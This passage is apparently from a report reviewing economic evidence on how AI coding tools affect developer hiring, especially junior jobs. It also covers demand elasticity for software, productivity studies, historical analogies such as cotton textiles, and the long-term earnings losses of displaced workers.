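The industry calculation also can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that affects only coders. If a bank moves its developer jobs to Bangalore and keeps its American tellers, coders' share of its American workforce falls just as it would if an AI tool had replaced them. The tax rule on software development poses a similar problem, although the slowdown also appears in industries with few coders, where the rule probably mattered less.

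### Advertisements that ask for more experience

In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) compared junior and senior developer jobs in Lightcast's data on American job advertisements, counting a job as junior if it asked for three years' experience or less. In the year after ChatGPT's release, junior advertisements fell by 14–15% relative to senior ones.

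The study also checked whether employers had lost interest in beginners generally. Junior advertisements in other computer and mathematical occupations fell by less, and in mechanical engineering, which is much less exposed to AI, there was no relative fall. The computer occupations are the better check, because mechanical engineering probably had no hiring boom in 2021 to correct and so could have escaped the slump for reasons unrelated to AI.

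Westby and colleagues also found that employers had started asking for more experience, mainly under the same job titles. The 15% fall could therefore reflect rewritten advertisements rather than lost jobs. Suppose employers advertise 100 junior and 100 senior jobs, then change eight of the junior advertisements to ask for four years' experience instead of two. There are now 92 junior and 108 senior advertisements, a relative fall of 15%. No job has disappeared, but somebody with one year's experience has eight fewer to apply for.

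The junior advertisements that remained asked more often for problem solving, communication and attention to detail. They did not shift towards specialist AI skills.

Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, found similar rewriting across the whole economy. They had a language model list the tasks in 9.4 million advertisements and judge which ones AI could do much faster. From the third quarter of 2023, employers advertised less of this work. Just over half of the decline came from a shift towards jobs less exposed to AI, and about 40% came from changes to the tasks within similar jobs. The shift between jobs accounted for most of the decline in senior roles, while both changes contributed in junior roles.

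Employers can raise their requirements without AI, though. Westby and colleagues cite earlier research showing that companies ask for more experience when applicants are plentiful and less when applicants are scarce. Developers were plentiful in 2023 because technology companies had just laid many of them off. The junior share also dropped almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, which seems too early for AI to explain the whole drop.

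These results seem to contradict those of Iscenko and Curto Millet, who used the same database and found that junior and senior advertisements fell roughly in parallel. But they pooled all the occupations most exposed to AI, so a difference between junior and senior advertisements that was confined to developers could have disappeared in the average.

### Contract reviews at 5,414 companies

The ideal experiment would give an AI tool to some companies at random and withhold it from others. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) approximates this using software purchasing paperwork. Raymond and Dillon had access to GitHub's sales records. Raymond works at MIT and Dillon at Microsoft Research, whose parent company owns GitHub and sells Copilot.

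The study followed 5,414 multinational firms that together employ 38% of American programmers. All of them already paid for GitHub's platform for storing and reviewing code when GitHub launched the company version of Copilot in January 2023, and their contracts scheduled regular reviews with GitHub. Developers at large companies can't install a new tool until lawyers, security staff and the purchasing department approve it. Those people already meet at a contract review, so approval takes much less effort then.

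A company with a review in February 2023 therefore tended to get Copilot sooner than one with a review in November. Companies had set these dates before Copilot was on sale to them, so the dates should be unrelated to how many developers each planned to hire in 2023.

A year after its review, a company was about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than one still waiting for a review, and its monthly hiring of technical staff was 7.6% lower. If the review affected hiring only through Copilot, the whole difference in hiring came from the one company in five that bought the tool because of the review. Raymond and Dillon divide the effect on hiring by the effect on Copilot adoption, using logarithms, and find that technical hiring at those companies fell by about a third. In quarterly data the fall is 29%, from about 55 technical hires to 39.

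The quarterly estimate is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 61% fall to a 9% rise, or from about 21 hires to about 60, so the true effect could be zero. The 7.6% fall among reviewed companies is only just statistically significant.

Two checks make other explanations less likely. Reviews held before Copilot's launch had no effect on hiring, so companies don't routinely cut hiring at review time. The later reviews had no effect on the hiring of accountants, which a company-wide freeze would have reduced.

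#### Which jobs the companies stopped filling

Junior software engineers bore most of the loss. Companies that bought Copilot because of a review hired about 40% fewer junior engineers, while their hiring of experienced engineers did not detectably fall. The 40% figure depends on the same division, so it is probably imprecise too.

To see whether coding itself made the difference, Raymond and Dillon had a language model read descriptions of jobs that started between 2018 and 2022 and estimate how much of each consisted of writing, testing or explaining code. The share was 47% for software engineering and 5% for design engineering, which is mostly hardware. After a review, the estimates for junior hiring were negative in all four of the roles with the most coding and positive in all four of the others. Only the combination of a junior post and a coding-heavy role predicted the fall. The statistical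 evidence for this pattern is much stronger than for the overall figure, and a general slump would be unlikely to produce it.

The companies also became choosier about experienced software engineers. New recruits had been out of university about 1.3 years longer, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points.

Departures did not rise detectably, nor did the total number of technical staff fall. Raymond and Dillon can rule out an increase in departures of more than about 12% across the reviewed companies, but only one in five of those companies bought Copilot because of the review. If the whole increase happened at those companies, departures there could have risen by more than half. A modest fall in hiring would barely change headcount in a year, because these companies lose and replace only a small part of their staff each month.

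Among the 4,509 firms that already had staff in India, Raymond and Dillon found no sign that Copilot led companies to move junior hiring there, which might have happened if it had made working with developers abroad easier. The estimated fall in technical hiring was about 6% in India and 3% in the companies' home countries, but both figures are too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from each other. These estimates also don't show whether companies were moving work to India for other reasons.

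The companies in the sample are large and old, averaging 8,284 employees and 47 years of age. A start-up might respond to cheaper code by taking on more projects and hiring more people.

### Copilot's share of the slump

Average technical hiring at these 5,414 companies fell from 55.3 people a quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024, for all reasons combined. Copilot's estimated effect is a similar drop, from 55 to 39, but the similarity is a coincidence. That estimate covers only the companies that bought Copilot because of a review.

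Raymond and Dillon work out how much of the actual fall, 16.1 hires a quarter, Copilot could explain under three assumptions:

| Assumption | Hires lost to Copilot, per firm per quarter | Share of the fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every firm responded as the average reviewed firm did | 1.7 | 10% |
| Only buyers similar to those that a review prompted to buy responded | 3.0 | 19% |
| Every buyer responded as strongly as those that a review prompted to buy | 8.1 | 51% |

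On these figures, other causes explain at least half of the fall in technical hiring. This is a reasonable estimate but not a strict limit, because the effect used in the calculation could be much larger or smaller than its central estimate. "Other causes" also include AI's influence on these companies by other routes, such as developers pasting questions into ChatGPT or managers freezing recruitment because they expected the tools to improve.

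The table covers technical staff at every level. The share could well be higher for beginners, because the effect was strongest for them. The invented region with 80 junior developers gives a rough idea. Each year 20 of them turn 26, and employers normally hire 20 replacements. If half the employers buy Copilot and hire 40% fewer juniors, employers in the region hire 16 a year in total, and after two years there are 72 juniors, 10% fewer than before. The number of American developers aged 22 to 25 fell by 20% between late 2022 and September 2025, so Copilot would explain about half of the fall.

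That figure is probably too high if small companies reacted less than multinationals, or if people the multinationals turned down became developers elsewhere. It is too low if other AI tools also reduced hiring.

### Denmark, Norway and Britain

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found no such effect in Denmark. In late 2024, they and Statistics Denmark surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven occupations with high AI exposure, including teaching, accounting and software development. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours up to December 2024, then compared workplaces that encourage staff to use chatbots with those that don't.

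Early-career employment in several of these occupations, including software development, fell in Denmark as it did in the United States, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encourage chatbots. Early-career workers make up about 8% of staff, and the estimates rule out an extra fall of more than a third of a percentage point in that share at the workplaces that encourage chatbots. About 43% of workplaces do so, so AI could explain at most 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points, of a national fall of about 0.6 points, which is a little under a quarter.

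The Danish and American results can be reconciled if the fall in junior hiring is concentrated in a few occupations. Suppose a quarter of early-career workers move out of the age group each year and a workplace hires 40% fewer replacements in every occupation. Early-career workers' share of staff would drop by about 0.8 points in a year, enough to detect in the Danish records. If hiring fell that much in only one of eleven equal-sized occupations, the share would drop by about 0.07 points, far too little to detect. Humlum and Vestergaard also report results for each occupation and find no significant effect for developers, but they caution that these estimates are much less precise.

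The comparison may also understate AI's effect. At workplaces that gave workers no encouragement, tools or training, about 40% had still used chatbots. If unofficial use reduced hiring, it did so in both groups, so the comparison would miss part of the effect. It would also miss hiring freezes that employers in both groups imposed in anticipation of AI.

*Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Kostøl, 2026) used data on all private-sector employment in Norway up to February 2026. Since October 2022, employment had grown by 0.1% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.3% in the least exposed. Because the data are a full count, this small gap is not due to sampling error. But the study compares broad groups of occupations, so job losses among young developers would barely change the result.

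In Britain the evidence points the other way. Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, tracked the British job market from 2021 to 2025 using millions of LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements. He found the largest declines in employment and pay at high-paying firms and in professional occupations, while lower-paid sectors were largely unaffected (King's College London, *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK*, 2025). He compares both firms and occupations (interview with Singh, *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, 2026).

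He measures how much of a firm's work AI could do, so a software company counts as highly exposed even if it bought no AI tools. High-paying British firms also faced rising interest rates, and many had grown quickly during the pandemic. His study shows that the pattern also appears outside America, but it separates the effects of AI from those of the technology slump less well than the Danish comparison does.

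### What a finding of "no effect" can rule out

Several American studies compare occupations in the monthly household survey and find no clear sign of an effect from AI. In one, Massenkoff and McCrory, researchers at Anthropic, ranked occupations by how much of their work people do with Claude. They found noticeable use for only 33% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, although Claude could in theory help with 94% (cited in Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026, *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*).

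Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, asked how large an effect such studies could miss. They re-estimated Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison and found that unemployment in the more exposed occupations had risen by 0.2 percentage points relative to the others, but the true change could be anything from a fall of 0.15 points to a rise of nearly 0.6. A rise of 0.6 points would be substantial next to the 2.8% unemployment rate for technology occupations in July. The unemployment rate for an occupation also excludes graduates who never found a first job.

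Meng and Chen estimate how much AI could have reduced employment from the time workers say it saves them. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers spent between 4.1% and 6.3% of their hours using generative AI and said it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours, or roughly 0.36 hours for each hour of use. If employers had cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved, employment would have fallen by about 0.36% for each 1% of working time spent with AI. Meng and Chen also re-estimated a comparison by the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, and found that the data are consistent with a fall of up to 0.39%.

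So employers could have cut jobs in proportion to all the time AI saved, and a study could still find no effect. AI had saved so little time that turning all of it into job cuts would have removed only about 2% of jobs across the economy, too few for a survey of 60,000 households to detect. Meng and Chen's limits depend on several assumptions, including that every occupation responds in the same way to an hour of AI use. Raymond and Dillon's results for juniors and seniors make that assumption doubtful.

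### Companies that were growing anyway

Kharazian and colleagues work at Ramp, which handles companies' cards and bills, and Revelio Labs, which compiles employment histories from online profiles. They matched payments to AI vendors with staff numbers at 21,559 American companies up to February 2026. Among the companies that bought AI, the third that spent the most per employee increased their staff by about 10% on average over the two years after they started buying it, compared with similar companies that started later. Their entry-level staff grew by 12%, and their entry-level engineers by about 6%.

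Kharazian and colleagues found no significant change among the lighter spenders. Their published margins of error rule out a fall of more than about 4% in those firms' total staff and about 6% in their entry-level engineers. But these limits apply to the number of people employed, which takes several years to fully reflect a drop in junior hiring.

The growth of the heavy spenders is weaker evidence of what AI does. They had 27 employees on average and paid about $34 per employee a month for AI, or some $900 in total. After eighteen months they had about a third more staff than the comparison companies, which would be nine people for a firm of 27. Software costing $900 a month is unlikely to have caused that. More likely, start-ups raised money from investors and spent it on both AI and recruitment. A third of all AI buyers in the sample had venture capital, compared with a tenth of the firms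 that never bought AI, and the buyers were already growing faster.

Comparing early buyers with later ones removes much of this difference. But the heavy spenders' staff numbers still diverged from the comparison group's in three of the eleven months checked before they bought anything. How well a company is doing can also affect when it buys AI, for example if it buys in the same month it wins a large contract.

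Raymond and Dillon show how badly this kind of self-selection can mislead. They compared firms that eventually bought Copilot with firms that never did, before and after ChatGPT's release. Hiring at the buyers fell by 10% relative to the other firms, while the buyers' technical headcount rose by 7%. A reader could take the first result as evidence that AI destroys jobs and the second as evidence that it creates them. But the buyers had hired unusually heavily in 2021, which made their later hiring look weak and left them with more staff.

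### What is established, and what agents could change

The best-supported finding covers only large companies that bought Copilot in 2023 and 2024. They probably hired fewer beginners to write code as a result, by leaving jobs unfilled. The contract reviews come closest to a random experiment, and the loss was concentrated in junior coding jobs, which is hard to explain without AI. There is also fairly good evidence that other causes account for half or more of the general fall in technical hiring. Estimates of AI's effect on young developers across the whole economy remain guesses, because no study has followed the applicants these companies turned down.

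Almost all of this evidence predates coding agents. The Danish records stop in December 2024 and Raymond and Dillon's data in June 2025. Anthropic began selling the company version of Claude Code in August 2025, and its rival Cursor followed in October. During the period Raymond and Dillon studied, Copilot mostly completed lines of code and answered questions, so their estimate is weak evidence about the effect of a tool that can finish a beginner's whole task.

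Researchers could study agents with the same method. Software companies sell new products and upgrades through existing contracts with fixed review dates, so researchers could again compare customers that get a tool earlier with those that get it later. If departures or the hiring of experienced engineers changed at companies that got agents early, the harm would have spread beyond beginners. Household surveys would also be more informative if they recorded how many hours people in each occupation spend using AI, as Meng and Chen recommend.

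The other explanations have also become easier to test, because interest rates have fallen and the tax rule no longer applies to work done in America. If high interest rates and the tax rule were the main causes, junior hiring should recover along with the rest of the software market. In the first year of the recovery, most of the increase in developer job ads was for senior jobs. If junior hiring still lags after another year or two, that would be strong evidence that AI is a cause, though employers who had grown used to hiring experienced people could produce the same pattern.

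Raymond and Dillon needed a year of hiring data after each review, and their paper appeared seventeen months after their data ended. On that schedule, a study of companies that bought agents in early 2026 would appear in mid-2028.

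## Whether demand for software can keep pace with output per developer

Coding tools can reduce hiring at the companies that buy them and still increase the total number of developers employed, if lower software prices bring in enough new orders to offset the labour saved on each one. Raymond and Dillon could measure only the net result at the firms they studied. Whether the profession grows or shrinks depends largely on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%.

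### When higher output creates jobs

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derived the condition for the cloth industry, but it applies to any product. Suppose each developer produces A times as much software as before and pay stays the same. The labour cost of a program falls to 1/A of its old level and, if software companies compete, so does the price. With an elasticity of ε, customers then buy A^ε times as much software. Dividing by output per developer gives the change in the number of developers:

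developers after ÷ developers before = A^ε ÷ A = A^(ε − 1)

If output per developer rises by half, A is 1.5 and the price falls by a third. The result depends on the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Software bought | Developers needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | +22% | −18% |
| 1.0 | +50% | no change |
| 1.5 | +84% | +22% |

A bigger productivity gain makes the change in the number of developers larger but does not reverse its direction. If output per developer triples, a demand elasticity of 0.5 means 42% fewer developers, and an elasticity of 1.5 means 73% more. On this reasoning, rapid progress in AI is not enough to predict job losses.

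The calculation assumes that customers get the whole saving. A software company with few competitors may keep some of it as profit, and some pays for the AI tools, which leaves less for price cuts. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) cites a report of an extreme case, in which the heaviest AI user at Meta could have cost the company more than $1.4 million in 30 days.

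If the price falls only to 1/A^s of its old level, where s is between 0 and 1, the exponent becomes sε − 1. With s at 0.5, a 50% rise in output per developer lowers the price by 18% instead of 33%. At an elasticity of 1.5, the number of developers then falls by about 10% instead of rising by 22%. It rises only if the elasticity exceeds 2. Banks and manufacturers that write software for their own use get the saving directly, so the original formula may fit them better.

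The formula also fails when programs need very little human work. Developers' pay is then such a small part of the price that reducing it further hardly makes software cheaper. In this invented example, pay starts at 60% of the price, the other costs of each program stay the same, and the elasticity is a generous 2.5:

| Output per developer | Price | Software bought | Developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
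| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 70 | 244 | 122 |
| 5 | 52 | 513 | 103 |
| 10 | 46 | 697 | 70 |
| 20 | 43 | 825 | 41 |

As output per developer grows, the number of developers rises and then falls, even though customers' sensitivity to price stays the same. The number rises only while the price elasticity of demand multiplied by pay's share of the price is more than 1. When output per developer is ten times its original level, pay is 13% of the price, so the elasticity would have to be nearly 8 for the number to keep rising. If AI needed no developers at all, demand for software would have no effect on their jobs.

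Automation has rarely replaced an entire occupation. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. But he limited his analysis to the next ten or twenty years, partly because AI might later replace many more occupations completely.

### Estimates of the elasticity

The elasticity of demand for software is hard to measure, partly because software prices rarely change while everything else stays the same, and the available estimates are proxies. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) treats the size of the demand response as an open empirical question.

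One estimate of the price elasticity of demand for software comes from the industry's growth. By Bessen's figures, output per developer rose by about 4.3% a year from 2003 to 2025, while total output rose by about 9.3%. If prices fell in line with output per developer and cheaper software caused all the extra demand, the elasticity would be a little over 2. But people also bought smartphones, moved their shopping online and became richer, so they would have wanted more software even at the old prices. If those changes account for 5 of the 9.3 points, the elasticity is just under 1. The industry's growth is therefore compatible with an elasticity above or below 1.

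Computers are another example of demand growing as prices fall. *It's Not What You Make, It's How You Use IT* (Bayoumi and Haacker, 2002) estimates that the relative price of a typical computer in the United States fell by around two-thirds between 1995 and 2000. Investment in information technology stayed at roughly the same share of the economy. If buyers spend a constant share of their income on something as it gets cheaper, its price elasticity of demand is about 1. But this was during an internet boom, when companies might have bought more equipment at any price, and the price data are for hardware, not software.

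The most recent proxy for software demand is demand for AI. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated that the short-run elasticity of demand for language models is just above 1, using records from Microsoft's cloud service and OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. They concluded that there was limited scope for the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. They call the estimate preliminary, and companies may find more uses for cheap models over several years than over a few weeks. The estimate is also a poor guide to jobs, because a company may buy more AI in order to employ fewer developers.

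Sales at a single company can also overstate how much market demand responds to lower prices, because a company that cuts its prices wins some customers from competitors. Raymond and Dillon warn that companies that adopt AI may grow by taking business from competitors, in which case the effect on jobs would be worse across the market than at those companies.

These proxies are all consistent with an elasticity near 1, the threshold between job gains and job losses. None is precise enough to show whether the elasticity for software is above or below 1.

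### Faster tasks

The other number in the formula is the gain in output per developer. For years the most repeated figure was 55%. According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), it came from GitHub's own researchers, who timed 95 developers writing a small web server in one two-hour exercise. An assistant probably helps most with small, self-contained programs like this one.

Experiments on ordinary work found smaller gains. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. Less experienced developers gained more. The effect was smaller still across all American developers, since many did not use AI or used it for only part of their work. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimates that AI raised the number of commits (saved batches of code changes)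 by 2.4% at the end of 2024.

METR's first experiment found that AI slowed developers down. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers submitted 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%, although the developers had expected AI to save them time.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time, METR (2026) estimates, AI cut the hours spent on a task by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first experiment and by 4% for the 47 new recruits. Neither estimate is precise enough to rule out no effect. An 18% cut would mean about 22% more tasks an hour.

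METR's estimates of how much AI speeds up developers are probably also too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put people off, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. METR thinks AI was probably speeding up developers more by early 2026 but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the speedup.

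The best evidence on coding agents at a large company comes from Murphy-Hill and colleagues at Microsoft. They studied engineers there who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, both command-line agents, in January 2026. They counted merged pull requests (code changes accepted into a project) and estimated how many the adopters would have merged without the tools, based on engineers who never used either one. Over nearly four months, the adopters merged about 24% more than that estimate, with a margin of error from 14% to 34%. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but the difference could be chance.

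These engineers had already used coding assistants for years, so the 24% comes on top of any gain from those assistants. But the engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, and those who did may have been about to start a productive stretch of work. The researchers ran the same comparison with a false start date in October 2025 and found no effect, which makes a general difference between the groups less likely. The count of merged changes also rises when people split their work into smaller pieces. The researchers also point out that Microsoft sells AI coding tools.

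### More code, a little more finished software

Customers buy finished programs, so the formula should use the gain in finished software per developer. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and measured their output at successive stages of development. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when the tools were less common.

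Developers who adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone produced 180% more commits, but contributed to only about 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases, the figure Robeco's newsletter quoted. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to review and the other work people still do before a release. Their model implies that AI's output and human effort must be combined in nearly fixed proportions, so even unlimited code would increase releases by only a limited amount.

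The difference matters a great deal for jobs:

| Measure of the gain | Gain in output per developer | Developers if elasticity is 0.5 | Developers if elasticity is 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Releases | 30% | −12% | +14% |
| Commits | 180% | −40% | +67% |

The smaller gain is closer to what customers receive today, but it may grow, because newer agents already do some of the later stages, such as preparing a pull request. Demirer and colleagues also found that the gain from Claude Code rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about better models.

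The estimates come from public projects on GitHub, which may differ from the private code of a bank or an insurer. Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start an ambitious project. Those who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, produced 23% more commits afterwards. That is too little to explain the whole rise in commits among AI users, but some of their gain probably also comes from when they adopted the tools.

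### Cotton cloth

The cloth industry shows that demand can grow faster than productivity for a long time and then stop doing so. American mills began using power looms in 1814. Over the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, according to Bessen, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour at the end of the century as at the beginning. Employment grew for over a century while machines took over most of the work of making each yard.

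Bessen's explanation is that cloth has many uses, some worth much more to people than others. A first set of clothes is worth buying at almost any price, but curtains are worth having only if cloth is cheap. When cloth was expensive, each fall in price made many more uses worthwhile. By the middle of the twentieth century, people had most of the clothes and other cloth goods they wanted, so lower prices no longer increased sales much. He estimates that the price elasticity of demand fell from about 2.1 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995.

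Without growing demand, each further improvement in the machines eliminated jobs. Mills weaving cotton and synthetic fabrics employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports explain some of that fall, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand. Steel and cars followed the same course, although car employment peaked nearly a century after textile employment.

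Bessen describes his elasticities as very rough. The American population and its income also grew enormously in the nineteenth century, so cheaper cloth was only one reason sales rose. Three industries that rose and then fell can't show how far along software is. But this history does show that a century of growth in demand doesn't guarantee growth in the next decade, which weakens any forecast that simply extends the software industry's past growth.

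### What enough software would look like

Cloth is an imperfect comparison for software because a company can sell a program to a million more people without writing it again, whereas every new shirt needs more cloth. Developers' jobs therefore depend on demand for new programs and for changes to old ones. Old programs will still need updates because tax laws, phones and security threats keep changing.

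Demand for software would be saturated when new software is no longer worth having even if it is almost free. The dental clinics that could finally afford a booking system might next order automatic reminders, then a program that reorders supplies. Eventually the next program would save a receptionist five minutes a week but take a day to learn, and a lower price wouldn't help because the limit would be the staff's time.

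Demand for consumer apps may already be near the point where it can't keep pace with output. Demirer and colleagues found that developers released about 100,000 new iPhone apps a month by April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 from 2023 to early 2025. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Downloads of new Android apps and Chrome browser extensions did not rise either.

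The new apps may be worse, or users may take longer to find good ones among so many, but the study can't show which explanation is correct. Many apps were already free before AI, so AI could not have made them cheaper for users. The figures don't cover software that companies order for their own use, where a lower price matters more.

In *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, the technology writer Stephan Schmidt (2026) agrees that cheaper code will lead to more software but thinks there will be fewer developer jobs. He argues that companies are short of good ideas rather than people to build them, and that restaurant owners and teachers will make much of the new software themselves.

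As the second argument shows, the formula wrongly assumes that developers write all the software. If a restaurant owner builds a menu app with an agent, software output rises and no developer gets any work. But if the owner would never have hired a developer, no developer has lost work either. Developers lose work when existing customers stop paying them and build the software themselves. Schmidt offers an opinion rather than data, and the argument about ideas seems too general. Many small firms have obvious uses for software that they could never afford, though large technology companies with thousands of developers may well be closer to running out of ideas.

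*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* describes how demand could instead keep growing. Companies used to write a program once and mostly leave it alone. Agents may make it cheap to keep adapting the program as its users' needs change. That would create much more software work, but developers would benefit only if the work still required them.

### Signs that demand is falling behind

If output per developer keeps growing at the 6% a year that Bessen found for 2022 to 2025, the number of developers will fall once total output grows more slowly than that. A sudden jump in productivity could also reduce the number of developers, even if demand didn't weaken. If every developer in the country gained Microsoft's 24% in a single year and total output grew by its usual 9.3%, employers would need about 12% fewer developers, unless lower prices raised demand.

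Unlike these growth rates, total spending on software doesn't need to be adjusted for price changes. If software prices fall while spending rises faster than developers' pay, the elasticity is probably above 1. If prices fall and spending stays flat, customers are keeping the savings or using them for something else. The spending figures should exclude what companies pay for AI models, because otherwise a company that replaces developers with agents could appear to be buying as much development as before.

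Employment could also fall because demand runs short or because agents no longer need much supervision, and employers' behaviour would help show which is happening. If demand were short, teams would finish the work on their lists and customers would turn down new projects even at lower prices. If agents were replacing their supervisors, companies would keep releasing more software while hiring fewer experienced developers. As long as finished code is waiting for review, companies still have a reason to employ people who can review it.

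## What a lost job, or a first job never found, costs

In February 2026, when the number of American developers reached a record, Block announced it was cutting about 40% of its staff. Developers can lose their jobs even while the profession grows, and people disagree about how much this harms them. Some expect a laid-off developer to find similar work within months, since by July there were nearly two job advertisements for every unemployed technology worker. Others expect scarring, a loss of pay or employment that lasts for years.

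Most of the evidence concerns displaced workers, meaning people who lost a job because their employer closed, cut their post or had too little work. Few people in these studies were developers, and many worked in factories in the 1980s.

### Following two groups of workers

A developer's own pay history can hide the loss. Suppose she earned $130,000, lost her job, and five years later earns $130,000 again. If similar developers who kept their jobs got a 3% rise every year, they now earn about $151,000, so she is $21,000 a year behind them. Economists therefore follow both groups and apply difference-in-differences:

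yearly loss = change in stayers' pay − change in displaced workers' pay

In the example, that is $21,000 − $0. The estimate is right only if both groups' pay would have changed by the same amount had nobody lost a job. That may not hold, because employers may lay off their weaker staff, whose pay would have grown more slowly anyway. To limit this problem, researchers focus on mass layoffs, in which a company cuts so much of its workforce that individual performance matters less. They also track everyone's pay for years before the layoffs, so that permanent differences between the groups cancel out.

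### Pennsylvania in the 1980s

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) became the model for later studies. It used a 5% sample of Pennsylvania's employees, with quarterly pay from 1974 to 1986, and compared 9,568 people who left their employers between 1980 and 1986 with 14,028 who stayed. Everyone in both groups had been with their employer since at least 1974. The study counted a departure as part of a mass layoff if the firm's workforce had fallen more than 30% below its late-1970s peak.

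Six years after a mass layoff, workers who had left the firm were still earning $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to 25% of their old pay. The gap hardly narrowed after the third year following the layoff. It had opened about three years before their jobs ended, partly because these workers had more temporary layoffs, and reached about $1,000 in their last quarter. A study that began only a year before the job loss would have underestimated the lost earnings by nearly 50%.

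People who left firms that were not shrinking much did far better, and their pay recovered within three to five years. But that group probably includes many who resigned for a better job, so their recovery is a poor guide to what happens after a small layoff.

Displaced factory workers who found another manufacturing job earned 18% to 20% less than expected, whether or not they stayed in the same industry. Those who left manufacturing earned 38% less. Losses around Pittsburgh, where unemployment was very high, averaged $700 a quarter more than around Philadelphia. But Jacobson and colleagues estimated that a job market as strong as Philadelphia's would have reduced the average long-term loss by only 30%. According to the published version, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), age and sex made only a slight difference.

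The sample excludes anyone who went a whole calendar year without pay from a Pennsylvania employer. This makes the losses look smaller by removing people who never worked again, and larger by removing people who found good jobs in other states.

### Adding up twenty years

*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) uses nationwide Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to compare men who were laid off with similar men who stayed with their employers in the year of the layoff and the two years after it. The laid-off men were 50 or younger, had been in the job for at least three years, and worked at firms that had at least 50 employees and shrank by 30% or more.

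Men who lost jobs in a recession earned 39% less than expected in the first year, and men who lost them in an expansion earned 25% less. Ten to twenty years later, the gap was still 15–20% for the recession group and about 10% for the expansion group.

To express this as one number, Davis and von Wachter add up the yearly losses and discount them, because a dollar lost in fifteen years matters less than a dollar lost now. At a discount rate of 5% a year, where L₁ is the loss in the first year:

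total loss = L₁ + L₂ ÷ 1.05 + L₃ ÷ 1.05² + … + L₂₀ ÷ 1.05¹⁹

They then divide the total by the man's average yearly pay before the layoff. The average is 1.71 years of pay, and it rises steeply with the national unemployment rate:

| Unemployment rate in the year of the job loss | Loss, in years of earlier pay | Loss, as a share of expected pay over 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 5% | 1.06 | 9.9% |
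| 5.0–5.9% | 1.56 | 10.9% |
| 6.0–6.9% | 1.58 | 10.7% |
| 7.0–7.9% | 2.07 | 14.4% |
| 8% or more | 2.82 | 19.8% |

Unemployment was 4.3% in January 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), so the top row is the closest match to the present market. That row is based on only about six years of layoffs, mostly in the boom of the late 1990s. The records stop in 2008, so the later losses in that row are projections. The national rate also understates the risk when one industry is in its own slump, as technology was in 2023.

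Davis and von Wachter took their method from von Wachter, Song and Manchester (2011), who tested whether it overstates losses. When they added people who had left their employers in other ways to the comparison group, the estimated losses fell by about a quarter, which would reduce 1.06 years to about 0.8. They prefer the higher estimates because comparing all workers at shrinking firms with all workers at other firms, whether or not they kept their jobs, gave much the same result as their main method.

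Young men lost more relative to their old pay than men in mid-career. Those aged 21 to 30 lost 2.1 years of pay on average and 4.0 years in recessions, while those aged 31 to 40 lost 1.2 years. A man in his twenties earns little compared with what he would soon have earned, so the same loss equals more years of his old pay. Women lost 1.5 years on average.

These losses are much larger than economists' standard models of job search predict. In those models, a worker who loses a job either finds another on similar terms or starts lower and works back up fairly soon. Even the model that came closest produced less than a quarter of the measured loss. The records of earlier laid-off workers are therefore evidence against expecting laid-off developers to recover within months, although the models support that expectation.

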